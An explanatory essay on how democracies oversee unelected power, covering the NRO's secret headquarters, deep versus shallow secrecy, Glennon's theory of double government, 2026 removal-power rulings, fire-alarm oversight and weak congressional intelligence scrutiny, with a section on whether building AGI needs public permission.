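# Oversight of secret power: how democracies watch agencies, laboratories and AI companies that no one elected

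## What is power outside elections, and what does overseeing it require?

Voters choose who holds some of the powerful posts in a democracy, but the people who run intelligence agencies, central banks, weapons laboratories and technology companies get their positions through appointment, hiring or ownership. A candidate for the United States Senate can expect opponents to search her finances, old speeches and private past, and to publish anything damaging. The director of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which develops, buys and operates American spy satellites, faces no such opponent. The government classified the office's existence for three decades. Its director also held a public post as assistant secretary of the Air Force for space, the Los Angeles Times (1996) reported. Senators could vote on his appointment to the Air Force post, which required their confirmation, while his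 NRO job and its large secret budget stayed off the public record.

Non-electoral power is the ability to shape outcomes for many people without holding elected office or answering directly to someone who does. An official who grants building permits has a little of it. It matters most where it amounts to transformative influence, meaning influence over a technology or decision large enough to change a whole society's security, economy or form of government. The European Central Bank has come close to that. In a London speech in July 2012, Mario Draghi, then its head, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Financial markets calmed at once, and from 2015 the bank bought government bonds and other assets at a rate of 60 to 80 billion euros a month. *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation* (Bovens and Schillemans, 2020) describes Draghi as much more powerful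 in those years than any finance minister in the European Union, though he was unelected and no parliament could dismiss him.

Holders of such power fall roughly into three groups that overlap a good deal. Secret agencies such as the NRO are hard to watch because they may lawfully withhold what they do. Technical bureaucracies such as central banks mostly work in the open, but outsiders struggle to tell their good decisions from their bad ones. Laboratories create the technology, and may belong to a government, like a nuclear weapons laboratory, or to shareholders, like an AI company. Political scientists have written mostly about public bodies. The definition that Bovens and Schillemans quote from Mark Thatcher and Alec Stone Sweet covers only governmental entities with a grant of specialised public authority. It excludes private laboratories, which can change how millions of people work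 or how armies fight without any such grant.

Holding power without being elected is not suspect in itself. Courts, audit offices and ombudsmen are unelected too, and Bovens and Schillemans point out that such bodies can restrain elected leaders who abuse their power.

### Where information disappears between voters and agencies

Political scientists often describe government in terms of principals and agents. A principal delegates work to an agent, who knows more about the work than the principal does. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, analyses parliamentary democracy as a set of such delegations, from voters to legislators, from legislators to the executive, and from the executive to agencies. At any link, the principal may pick a bad agent (adverse selection), or the agent may behave badly when nobody is looking (moral hazard). In Strøm's view,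 parliamentary government may be particularly well suited to the problem of selection but is less certain to prevent misbehaviour afterwards. Campaign scrutiny also works mainly on selection, whereas the main worry about a secret agency is what it does once it has been funded.

The NRO's headquarters shows how basic information about an agency can fail to reach senior officials. In the early 1990s the agency began building four office towers, with about a million square feet of space, on 68 acres near Dulles airport outside Washington. Its cover story was that they belonged to Rockwell International, a defence contractor. Leon Panetta, who had directed the White House budget office, did not know that the government owned the towers, according to the Los Angeles Times report *White House Kept in Dark on $310-Million Spy Office*.

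In the U.S. Senate's debate on the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995* (1994), one speaker asked, "Did we know or did we not know?" Congress had some information, because the NRO had briefed staff in November 1992 on its plan for four towers at $175 per square foot, which comes to about $175 million for a million square feet. The Senate committee's auditors later found a budget of $347 million. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since a construction rate may well leave out land and equipment, but anyone who calculated the total from that rate would have arrived at about half the real cost.

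Members of the House Intelligence Committee rejected the charge of deception and said that the agency had kept Congress informed, the Los Angeles Times reported in *House Panel Defends Spy Satellite Agency* (1994). Both accounts can be true, because the agency informed the staff but in a form that hid the total. Senators either never heard the information or did not take it in, and the budget director heard nothing. Voters could not have learned of it from legislators who were arguing over what they knew.

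### What an overseer needs

Oversight is the examination of an institution by outsiders who can obtain information, judge it and act on it. It differs from running the institution. *Oversight and its Challenges*, published by E-International Relations, distinguishes reviewing intelligence work, which allows others to hold its directors accountable, from controlling or managing the agencies.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing documents is not enough, because no particular body has to examine them.

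That account assumes that a forum already exists and that the actor already feels obliged to come before it. Both may be missing when the institution is secret or technical. Oversight then has four requirements: the overseer must know there is something to ask about, be able to compel answers, be competent to judge them, and have both a motive and the means to act.

Oversight failed in Panetta's case because he did not know the building was the government's. A White House budget director has good reason to ask about a costly government building in Virginia, but this one seemed to belong to Rockwell.

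Sometimes overseers know exactly what they want but cannot get it. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) gives the example of photographs of detainee abuse, then the subject of the leading American secrecy dispute. The public knew the government was withholding the pictures but could not see them.

Overseers also need enough expertise to judge what they see. The European Central Bank's bond purchases were public knowledge, but Bovens and Schillemans write that nobody really knows what the programme's long-term consequences will be. They describe elected politicians and many ministry civil servants as generalists who lack the technical or legal knowledge that such fields demand. Even weekly hearings might therefore do little to help legislators judge whether the purchases were wise.

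The British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, is an example of an overseer short of resources. The British Foreign Policy Group's *Effective parliamentary scrutiny of foreign defence and security policy* reports that the committee's chairman, Lord Beamish, has complained that its resources have not increased since 2013 while the agencies have expanded. Beamish also objects that the committee sits within the Cabinet Office, an organisation it is supposed to oversee, and says that the safeguards for its staff's independence are gone. As chairman, he has an interest in asking for more money, but his objection to where the committee sits is harder to dismiss.

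The NRO's overseers already had the powers to question, judge and punish, and they did fairly well once they knew what to ask. A Senate committee audit uncovered the agency's headquarters project in Virginia, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Huge Spy Office Sneaks Up on Senators*. The committee's questions about the building then led to the discovery of unspent funds that one Senate aide called a "pot of gold" (Los Angeles Times, 1995). In February 1996 the defence secretary and the head of the CIA dismissed the NRO's director and deputy director, and The Spokesman-Review quoted their statement that the agency's management had to improve.

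### Shallow and deep secrets

Pozen's article explains how secrecy can remove the first requirement altogether. It builds on a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988 for disputes between private parties. A secret is shallow if outsiders know something is being withheld, and deep if they do not know there is anything to ask about. For example, a boss's closed meeting about an employee's performance is a shallow secret if the employee knows it took place, and a deep one if she does not.

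Inside a government the line blurs, because some officials know, others half-know, and the public may suspect. Pozen therefore treats depth as a matter of degree and measures it in four ways:

- How many people know of the secret. Each additional person is another possible source of a leak or an objection.
- What sorts of people know. If CIA officers plan to assassinate a foreign leader and tell only one another, the secret is deeper than if they also tell a few Justice Department lawyers, whose main duty is to enforce the law.
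- How much they know, including whether they understand roughly what is missing and how to go about finding it.
- When they know. If the public learns of the plot just after the killing, it learns too late to influence anything.

A secret is deepest when a small group of similarly placed officials hides its existence from the public and from other officials, who then cannot learn about, check or influence what the group does. How deep a secret is depends heavily on how one describes it. The atomic bomb project was a shallow secret when described as a wartime weapons programme, because everyone expected one, but a deep secret when described as a nuclear programme, because hardly anyone expected that.

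The NRO moved along this scale in both directions. In April 1961 the Pentagon's unclassified telephone directory still listed an Air Force office for satellite reconnaissance. Richelson's *Out of the Black* (2008) traces what followed. Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, and President Kennedy and his advisers feared that Soviet leaders would feel compelled to attack satellites too if the United States openly acknowledged them. In September 1961 the Defense Department and the CIA set up the NRO and classified its existence. A newspaper first mentioned it in 1971, but so briefly that nobody followed up the story. An accidental disclosure in a congressional report led to a major article in the *Washington Post* in 1973. For some years afterwards the Pentagon's press office would confirm the NRO's existence if a reporter asked, but it later stopped doing so. The Department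 of Defense's *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992) formally acknowledged the NRO in a single page that named its director and described its mission.

Outsiders can investigate a shallow secret by demanding the document, questioning the minister, or piecing together what they already have, but they have no reason to start investigating a deep one. *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010), published by Unredacted, points out that people using the Freedom of Information Act, the American law for requesting government records, will find it difficult to request information they don't know exists. Subpoenas and expert staff don't help either, because nobody knows where to direct them. In Pozen's terms, shallow secrecy inhibits oversight, while deep secrecy nullifies it and leaves outsiders to rely on the good faith of the secret-keepers.

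There is still a case for some deep secrets, and Pozen takes it seriously. Some operations fail if outsiders learn even their general outline. Health officials studying an unfamiliar virus might say nothing for a while to avoid causing panic over something harmless. Pozen objects that this defence lets the secret-keepers decide which outcomes are better. Whether avoiding panic matters more than letting people take their own precautions is a question of values as well as epidemiology, and the officials have no special authority on values.

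Shallow secrets can be worrying too. In a later article, the legal scholar Jenny-Brooke Condon draws attention to those that conceal illegal or potentially illegal conduct. People may know that a programme exists without knowing that it breaks the law.

### Does scrutiny follow visible rivals?

These ideas suggest that democracies scrutinize people who have visible rivals and tend to miss institutions that are secret or technical. Part of the reasoning comes from Pozen, who points out that Congress contains more than one party, each with an incentive to expose the other's misconduct, while the executive branch has no such built-in pressure towards openness. A research director may have critics, but usually has no opponent who could win the job by discrediting them.

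Don Moynihan and Don Kettl, scholars of public administration, argue in *"Unelected Bureaucrats" Are More Accountable Than You Think* that American civil servants may be more constrained than elected politicians. Inspectors general investigate them, congressional committees call them to hearings, journalists can request their emails, and courts can review the rules they write. A federal employee may not accept a gift worth more than $20, while a politician can take large bundles of campaign donations from people who want something.

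This is a good answer to the slogan that unelected means unaccountable, but a weaker one to the narrower claim about secrecy and expertise. Moynihan and Kettl use examples of people who work in public view, such as weather forecasters, air-traffic controllers and benefits counsellors, and several of the tools they list are useful only to someone who already knows that a decision exists. The NRO's towers are evidence for both sides. The agency hid a million square feet of offices from the White House budget director, but Senate auditors found them by looking for themselves (a "police patrol", in the jargon of political science), without waiting for a complaint (a "fire alarm").

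### Does building a transformative technology need public permission?

Accountability in Bovens's sense requires an actor to explain its conduct after the fact. That could be too late for a technology that may be hard to undo. *AGI and Democracy* (2023), by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former Biden White House adviser Alex Pascal, makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as a system able to perform any cognitive function at least as well as the median human.

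Lazar and Pascal argue that in a democracy the people are sovereign and govern together as equals, and that AGI could disrupt economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention. In their view its arrival is not inevitable but depends on choices that a few people at very few companies are now making. They therefore want guardrails and also a "democratic greenlight", a public decision on whether to build AGI at all. They cite human cloning to show that societies can hold a technology back.

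Lazar and Pascal think companies that consult the public do not meet this demand, because whoever invites the input also controls the agenda and decides where input is welcome. Once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, that money will determine the agenda whatever the corporate structure. If the public did choose AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want close democratic oversight and a strong publicly funded research effort alongside the private one. Even then, they see a danger that people might hand the work of governing to a system simply because it performed better.

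The opposing view is that people in a free society may do whatever the law does not forbid, so a company does not need a vote to conduct lawful research, just as an author does not need one to publish a book. Legislatures can restrict dangerous work whenever they choose, and courts can award damages for harm. If elected representatives have left a line of research alone, that is also a result of the democratic process. A permission rule would also require someone to judge in advance which projects are transformative, probably another powerful technical bureaucracy that no one elected.

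The cloning example supports Lazar and Pascal's argument less than they suggest. Human cloning is a definite procedure that a statute can name, whereas they admit that AGI is very hard to define, though they think a consensus is emerging. But the opposing view relies heavily on treating legislative silence as consent. Silence can count as consent only if legislators know what a laboratory is building and understand it well enough to object, and a private company may have no duty to tell them.

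## How do unelected officials come to hold large power?

Legislators cannot object to work they do not know about, and officials have much influence over what legislators know. The German sociologist Max Weber based his account of bureaucratic power on this. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he compared a minister facing a department to an amateur facing experts. Ministers come and go, while officials spend their careers in one field. Officials also learn things they could only learn on the job, such as what the files contain, what the department tried ten years ago and who objected. A parliament can hire its own engineers or economists to match officials' technical training, but it cannot see the files unless officials hand them over.

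Weber called the "official secret" an invention of bureaucracy. He accepted that diplomacy and military planning need some secrecy, but thought officials kept far more secret than that, because a poorly informed parliament is weak. He wanted the German parliament to have a right of inquiry, so that its committees could inspect files and question officials under oath. He also thought the power of experts was limited, because a well-trained bureaucracy will work for almost anyone who takes control of it. An occupying army, he noted, need only replace the people at the top.

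Knowledge helps officials resist instructions, but some agencies can also get politicians to accept projects the politicians never wanted. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a study of American departments between 1862 and 1928, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter attributes this power to reputation. An agency first shows that it can do something valuable that no one else can. It then builds support among groups with little else in common, so that no single party or lobby can claim it. Opposing the agency then does a politician more political harm than giving way. Gifford Pinchot, the first head of the U.S. Forest Service, won over scientists, newspaper editors and many western ranchers, and in 1905 Congress moved the forest reserves from the Interior Department to his control. President Taft was still able to dismiss him for insubordination in 1910, but the resulting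 quarrel helped split the Republican Party.

A secret agency cannot build a public following, so it has to earn its reputation among the few people allowed to see its secrets, mainly the president and some members of Congress.

*The Power Elite* (1956), by the sociologist C. Wright Mills, describes company executives, military commanders and senior figures in the executive branch as one circle. Mills argued that the Second World War and the Cold War had concentrated the big decisions in these three hierarchies, whose choices affected one another, so their leaders had to coordinate. Similar schooling and movement between posts made that easier. Charles Wilson, for instance, went straight from running General Motors to running the Defense Department in 1953. Mills thought Congress was left with only the middle-sized questions. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected in 1958 that shared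 backgrounds do not prove that a group governs. He argued that proof requires finding decisions on which the group wanted something different from other people and got its way.

President Eisenhower, who had appointed Wilson, gave the best-known warning in his televised farewell address of 17 January 1961. He described a permanent arms industry and a large standing military, a combination new to the United States, and cautioned against the "unwarranted influence" of this "military-industrial complex". He thought the country needed both, but he worried that so much money and so many jobs would give people in every state a stake in more military spending.

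A less famous passage of the speech concerns scientific research, which had become so expensive that the government paid for much of it. Eisenhower feared that scholars would study whatever won them government contracts, and that public policy might become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". He had expressed a related worry about expertise in a 1956 letter, which Michael Glennon (2014) quotes in *National Security and Double Government*. Eisenhower shuddered at the thought of a successor without a military background, who would not know where to cut the services' budget requests safely. Such a president would be in the position of Weber's amateur minister.

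### Glennon's theory of double government

Glennon, a professor of international law at Tufts University, wanted to explain why American security policy barely changed when Barack Obama, a sharp critic of George W. Bush's policies, succeeded him. He borrowed his answer from Walter Bagehot, the Victorian editor of *The Economist*. In *The English Constitution* (1867), Bagehot divided British government into "dignified" institutions (the monarchy and the House of Lords) and "efficient" ones (the House of Commons, the Cabinet and the prime minister). The efficient institutions governed, while the history and ceremony of the dignified ones made people willing to obey. Bagehot called the result a "disguised republic", and thought people would lose confidence in it if they understood how much power had moved to the efficient institutions. Glennon admits that Bagehot may have overstated British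 gullibility, since few people in 1867 can have believed that Queen Victoria ran the country.

In Glennon's American version, the ceremonial institutions are Congress, the courts and the presidency. He calls them "Madisonian", after James Madison, who helped design the Constitution's checks and balances. A "Trumanite" network of several hundred senior military, intelligence, diplomatic and law-enforcement officials makes the main decisions on security. The name refers to President Truman, under whom Congress passed the National Security Act of 1947. That law created the CIA and the National Security Council, and Truman later set up the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Glennon claims that even the president now has little real control over the general direction of security policy.

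In his account, power moves because people on each side respond to their own incentives, above all to who bears the consequences of mistakes, and not because of a plot. If the country spends too much on security, Congress has to vote for the taxes, while the agencies gain staff and authority. If it spends too little and an attack succeeds, the agencies face the inquiry. Officials therefore have good reason to overstate threats, and programmes grow more easily than they shrink.

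In 2004, only 247 of the 668,000 civilian employees at the Defense Department and related agencies were political appointees, so presidents must rely on career officials even to supervise other career officials. Career officials can also act quickly in an emergency, while Congress has to hold hearings and courts have to wait for briefs. Congress can't easily check whether the emergency is real, because the people who assess the threat belong to the network that stands to gain from it.

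Secrecy makes it hard to find out who made a decision. In July 2013, after the Egyptian military had overthrown the country's president, reporters asked State Department spokeswoman Jen Psaki who had decided not to formally determine whether the overthrow was a coup. American law forbade military aid after a coup. Psaki would attribute the decision only to "the national security team". A forum of the kind Bovens describes cannot question people who have not been named.

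Cautious officials inside the network tend to keep existing policy, because continuing someone else's programme risks less embarrassment if it fails than proposing a new one. When Obama asked eighteen senior advisers during a review of the war in Afghanistan whether anyone thought the United States should leave, nobody spoke. Elected politicians go along as well, since they can take credit for popular measures and would look weak if they admitted that others were in charge. Glennon thinks both sides need the appearance of elected control, because the network has no public standing of its own.

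### Does continuity show who was in charge?

Much of Glennon's evidence is a long list of Bush policies that survived under Obama. The military prison at Guantánamo Bay stayed open. The new administration claimed the power to hold accused terrorists, including American citizens, without trial, and the NSA collected the telephone records of millions of Verizon customers. John Rizzo, a former acting general counsel of the CIA, said Obama had changed virtually nothing in the agency's programmes except harsh interrogation. Many officials also stayed, including Robert Gates as defence secretary and Robert Mueller as FBI director.

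Rizzo's exception is important because it suggests that a president who wanted to end a secret programme could do so. Other policies expanded. Obama authorised about six times as many drone strikes in Pakistan as Bush had. Glennon counts this as continuity, but it could equally reflect Obama's preference for drones over ground troops. On strikes in Pakistan and on wiretapping, voters got roughly what Obama had led them to expect. As a candidate, in August 2007, he said that he would strike terrorist leaders in Pakistan if its government would not, and in July 2008 he voted in the Senate for a law that widened the government's wiretapping powers.

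Law explains some of the rest. Congress authorised military force three days after the attacks of September 2001, and that authorisation remained in effect throughout. According to a footnote in Glennon's article, Obama's lawyers cited a statute Congress passed in 2006 when they told a court that detainees could not rely on the Geneva Conventions. From 2011 Congress also barred the government from bringing Guantánamo prisoners to the United States. So legislators, whom Glennon places on the ceremonial side, did a great deal to keep the prison open.

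The threat also carried over. Voters would have blamed either president for another September 11, so presidents, like their officials, have an incentive to provide too much security. Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, said during the Afghanistan debate that no Democratic president could go against military advice, especially if he had asked for it. His remark describes a president who is under pressure from generals and also fears that voters will think him weak.

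Dahl's test requires cases in which the president and the officials wanted different things, and Glennon's best example is probably the Afghanistan review. In *Shadow Government and the Eclipse of Democracy*, a review of the book that grew out of Glennon's article, Clifford Bob recounts Obama's complaint that military leaders had offered him only the troop increase they favoured. They had made the alternatives look absurd, and senior officers threatened to resign together if he refused. Obama sent about 30,000 more troops but also announced a date for starting to withdraw them.

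Presidents have won other contests with unelected officials. *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* calls the theory "only partly correct" and points out that the White House led policy on Iran, Israel and Cuba, in reality as well as in appearance. Cuba is a particularly awkward case for Glennon's theory because American hostility to its government had lasted half a century. Two White House aides negotiated with the Cubans in secret for about eighteen months before Obama announced in December 2014 that the two countries would restore relations. Most of the State Department did not know about the talks, so in this case secrecy helped an elected president get around the officials.

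Glennon could reply that presidents can attend to only a few such initiatives, while surveillance and covert operations continue every day without presidential involvement. That is reasonable, but it supports a narrower theory, in which officials control whatever the president has no time for.

Bob also finds it hard to tell who belongs to which camp. Bush's officials pressed CIA analysts for intelligence that would support the invasion of Iraq, which is close to the reverse of what Glennon describes. Glennon also argues that the network's occasional defeats help maintain the illusion that elected officials are in control. If so, its defeats support his theory as much as its victories do, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. This uncertainty matters in practice because, as Bob points out, strengthening the president makes sense if unelected officials are the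 problem but would make matters worse if presidents already have too much power.

### When officials refuse

Unelected officials sometimes protect the public from the people it elected. In 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's White House counsel, gave the head of the federal tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and then locked it in his safe. Neither Walters nor Shultz had been elected, but their refusal was more democratic than the request from an elected president's White House.

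Nixon could have dismissed both men at any time, so they had no legal protection when they refused. Congress has not wanted to rely on such courage, so it barred presidents from removing the commissioners of bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". It also gave most career civil servants a right to appeal against dismissal. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has challenged both protections and removed a number of inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs.

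In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He cited none of the reasons for removal that the statute allows. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which followed *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had upheld the same limits on removal against President Roosevelt. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

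Chief Justice John Roberts began from the Constitution's grant of executive power to a single president, who needs subordinates to use that power on the president's behalf. He reasoned that they answer to the president only if the president can dismiss them, and that voters can hold the president responsible only for people the president controls. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues in the government's name under some 80 statutes, and Roberts considered that power executive. He also doubted that independence produces neutral expertise, and thought it often just makes an agency more subservient to Congress. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurrence, in which he found the old faith in impartial technical experts a little "quaint".

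Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, called the decision "grievously wrong", according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). She accused the majority of turning a duty to carry out the laws into a licence to defy them. The Constitution contains no clause on removal, and the dissenters found early opinion on it far more divided than Roberts allowed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. Slaughter herself said that presidents could now replace watchdogs with "lapdogs", according to FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*.

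Roberts's argument depends heavily on elections. He wants to remove a weak link in Strøm's chain of delegation, the one between the president and the agencies, so that voters know whom to blame. But voters choose a president every four years, on many issues, and a second-term president will not face them again. They are unlikely to punish a president for one improper order to one commission, even if they hear of it.

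On the day of that ruling, the Court also upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal, citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition", and let Lisa Cook keep her seat on its board while her case continues. Dozens of other commissions have protections like the FTC's, and the Congressional Research Service considers them precarious. Congress could still require a quorum, or a supermajority vote that would give the minority party's members a veto, though such rules might make it hard for an agency to act.

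### Control over the career civil service

Trump's quarrel with career officials rests on a diagnosis close to Glennon's. In a final rule of February 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (2026) allowed agencies to move "policy-influencing" posts into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, whose holders keep career jobs but have no protection against dismissal. The rule's stated targets include poor performers and staff who "obstruct the democratic process by intentionally subverting Presidential directives". The president had concluded that "policy resistance" was a significant problem, according to the passage of the rule quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* (2026). The complaint is also managerial. Two-thirds of senior federal executives say their agencies rarely or never reassign or dismiss underperforming managers, according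 to the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, the order of 3 June 2026 that made the transfers.

The order covered about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions, nearly all at or above the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale, according to FedManager's *Schedule Policy/Career Takes Effect as Agencies Begin 8,000 Employee Conversions*. The administration had first estimated 50,000. Even so, the people in these posts are well placed to check a president. They include the lawyers who determine whether an agency's actions are legal, according to Partnership for Public Service's *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles*, as well as budget officers and the staff of independent boards. If these employees file whistleblower complaints, their own agency will investigate instead of the separate Office of Special Counsel, according to Global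 Government Forum's *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms*. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the order, argues that Congress mandated the protections the order removes.

The administration has also dismissed civil servants outside the new category by citing the president's constitutional powers directly. Judges have been less receptive to this argument. The Justice Department fired Maurene Comey, a Manhattan prosecutor with outstanding reviews and the daughter of former FBI director James Comey, an old enemy of Trump's. It later relied on *Slaughter* to defend the dismissal. Judge Jesse Furman (2026) rejected the argument in October in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, because Supreme Court decisions going back almost two centuries allow Congress to limit the removal of lower-ranking officers. He awarded her back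 pay, and the department said it would appeal, according to The Pulse of NH's *Judge rules Trump DOJ ‘unlawfully’ fired Maurene Comey*. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, agreed in June to have all its judges hear another case about such firings, as Wagner (2026) reported in *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*.

| Official | Can the administration dismiss at will? (December 2026) |
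|---|---|
| Director of the CIA, defence secretary | Yes, as before 2025 |
| FTC commissioner | Yes, since June 2026 |
| Governor of the Federal Reserve | No, only for cause |
| Career official in Schedule Policy/Career | Yes, subject to a lawsuit |
| Career federal prosecutor | No, under the Comey ruling, which the government plans to appeal |

These events count against the strongest version of Glennon's theory, because presidents who were mere figureheads could not have imposed such changes on their own officials. Secrecy and expertise did not protect the jobs of everyone in the network he describes, either. The CIA dismissed officers over their alleged involvement in diversity work, and in November 2026 an appeals court left in place a ruling that let them appeal, according to Varona (2026), in *4th Circ. Keeps CIA Officers' Appeal Rights In DEI Firing Suit*.

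Yet presidents could always dismiss the heads of the CIA and the Pentagon, and Glennon developed his theory to explain why presidents had so little control over those agencies anyway. *Slaughter* gives a president more power over regulators such as the FTC, but no new information about what the security agencies are doing. A new director still has to learn the work from the staff and the files, and a president can punish only the resistance he hears about. A determined president can therefore usually prevail on the few matters the White House follows closely, but officials keep most of their influence over the rest. Congress lost more in June 2026 than either the president or these officials, because it had created the independent commissions partly so that some senior officials could refuse a president and keep their jobs.

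## Why do legislators watch rivals more closely than secret programmes?

Congress can still investigate officials whom it can no longer protect from the president. But investigations take time and staff, so members must choose which are worth pursuing. Political scientists complained for decades that members seldom investigated. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, answered that the critics had missed a method that took less time and staff.

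In police-patrol oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's activities through audits, hearings and visits, to find or deter violations. In fire-alarm oversight, they arrange for other people to look for violations. Congress can require an agency to publish its draft rules and invite comments. It can also give citizens the right to sue, and its members can keep staff to handle constituents' complaints. Congress then waits for a farmer, a trade union or an environmental group to object.

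McCubbins and Schwartz assume that legislators want credit from people who might support them. A patrol earns little credit because most of the activities it inspects harm nobody, and because it inspects only a sample, it misses many of the violations that anger supporters. A fire alarm is raised by someone who will be grateful for help, and the people who complain do much of the work of finding the problem. McCubbins and Schwartz thought fire alarms might also control agencies better. Laws are often vague, and complaints show legislators what the wording means in practice. An agency that expects complaints may also behave well enough to avoid them, so a legislature can be in control even when it looks idle.

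All this depends on outsiders who can see the harm, trace it to an agency and tell a legislator. A farmer who loses a subsidy can do all three, but someone whose phone records the NSA has copied feels no effect, and taxpayers who overpay for a secret satellite cannot trace the loss.

### Why the number of observers matters

Fire alarms become much less reliable when few people can see a problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose a programme has a fault, and each of n observers independently has a probability q of noticing it. The chance that they all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one notices is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

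If each observer has a 1 in 200 chance of noticing (q = 0.005), the chance that somebody notices is about 99% with 1,000 observers and about 2.5% with five. It takes 139 observers to reach even odds, and five people could match the thousand only if each had a 63% chance of noticing.

People inside a secret programme probably see more than a random outsider. If each of the five has a 20% chance of noticing the fault, the chance that at least one notices rises to 67%. But an insider also has to be willing to speak. If only one in twenty of those who notice the fault would report it, the chance that anyone reports it falls to about 5%.

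Independence is a strong assumption. If the 1,000 observers form 20 groups of 50, and everyone in a group reads the same newsletter and notices the same things, they amount to only 20 observers and the chance falls below 10%. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin and Moore, 2023) describes a case in which having many observers did not help. About 9,500 current and former Border Patrol agents belonged to a secret Facebook group, begun in 2016, where members joked about migrants' deaths. The news organisation ProPublica exposed it only in 2019, and a House committee later found that the agency had known of the misconduct for years. The members could all see the posts, but they shared an employer and presumably much of an outlook.

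### When should a legislator believe an alarm?

Many observers will also raise false alarms. Kathleen Bawn points out in *Comment on Lupia and McCubbins* that alarms come from groups with a stake in an agency's decisions, so their reports aren't necessarily credible. A company whose drug has failed a safety review, for example, has a motive to call the regulator incompetent.

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, rejected two common assumptions, that expert officials will always mislead legislators and that oversight is enough to stop them. They built models to work out when each is true. In a companion article, *Who Controls?* (1994), they describe four conditions that help a legislator learn from an informant who knows more:

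- The informant has visibly paid a price to act. Someone who spends $100 pressing for a change must think it worth at least $100.
- Lying carries a penalty.
- The informant and the legislator want the same outcome.
- The legislator may be able to check the claim.

A penalty deters an informant from lying only if it exceeds what the informant would gain from the lie. In one example, lying costs an informant $10. The informant would gain $8 if the legislator wrongly accepted one bad proposal and $13 if the legislator wrongly accepted another. The penalty prevents the first lie but not the second, so legislators remain exposed to the most profitable lies.

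Secrecy weakens several of these conditions. A legislator can check a farmer's story by telephoning the neighbours, but can't easily check a claim about a classified programme. The contractors who know most about a spy satellite usually want the same thing as the agency buying it. A penalty for lying deters people only if someone might discover the lie. Officials who visibly risk their careers by speaking out still show that they are sincere, though they may be wrong. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2023), which examines voters who rely on rival candidates and interest groups for warnings, also treats verifiability as one of the main influences on whether alarms work.

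Lupia and McCubbins argue that American legislators can learn about their agents and control them better than ordinary members of the British or Japanese parliaments can. But their model begins when an agent puts a proposal to the legislature, which accepts it or keeps the existing policy. A deep secret may never reach Congress as a proposal. Agencies do have to ask for money every year, which gives members a regular chance to ask questions if they want to and know how.

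### How much attention do the intelligence agencies get?

In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, the political scientist Amy Zegart counted the hearings that fifteen House and Senate committees held in 1985, 1990, 1995, 2000 and 2005. The intelligence committees ranked at the bottom in every year but one. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, including classified ones, while Energy and Commerce held 77, Oversight and Government Reform 91, and Foreign Affairs 104. Between 1985 and 2005 the Senate Intelligence Committee considered an average of six bills a year, compared with 118 for Foreign Relations and 241 for Commerce.

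The figures for bills are weak evidence, since a committee that handles a small group of agencies has less to legislate about than one responsible for much of the economy. The hearing counts are better, but as Zegart acknowledges, nobody can count the staff's phone calls and emails, or the plans that officials drop to avoid explaining them to a committee. She also interviewed more than 80 current and former intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff, and nearly all of them thought oversight was bad and getting worse.

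Zegart's main explanation is that voters don't reward legislators for overseeing intelligence. Members of an intelligence committee can't tell constituents much about what they do there. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told her that no member "ever gets a bridge built or a road paved" by serving on one. Farmers cluster in states such as Iowa and reward senators who understand crop subsidies, whereas people who care about intelligence live all over the country. Only 4% of the 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory dealt with foreign policy of any kind. Companies that build spy satellites, unlike those that build fighter jets, have to lobby in private.

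The House Foreign Affairs Committee held more than four times as many hearings as the Intelligence Committee, so voters' indifference to foreign policy can't be the only reason the Intelligence Committee held so few. Foreign Affairs can hold most of its hearings in public, which gives its members a chance of appearing on the news.

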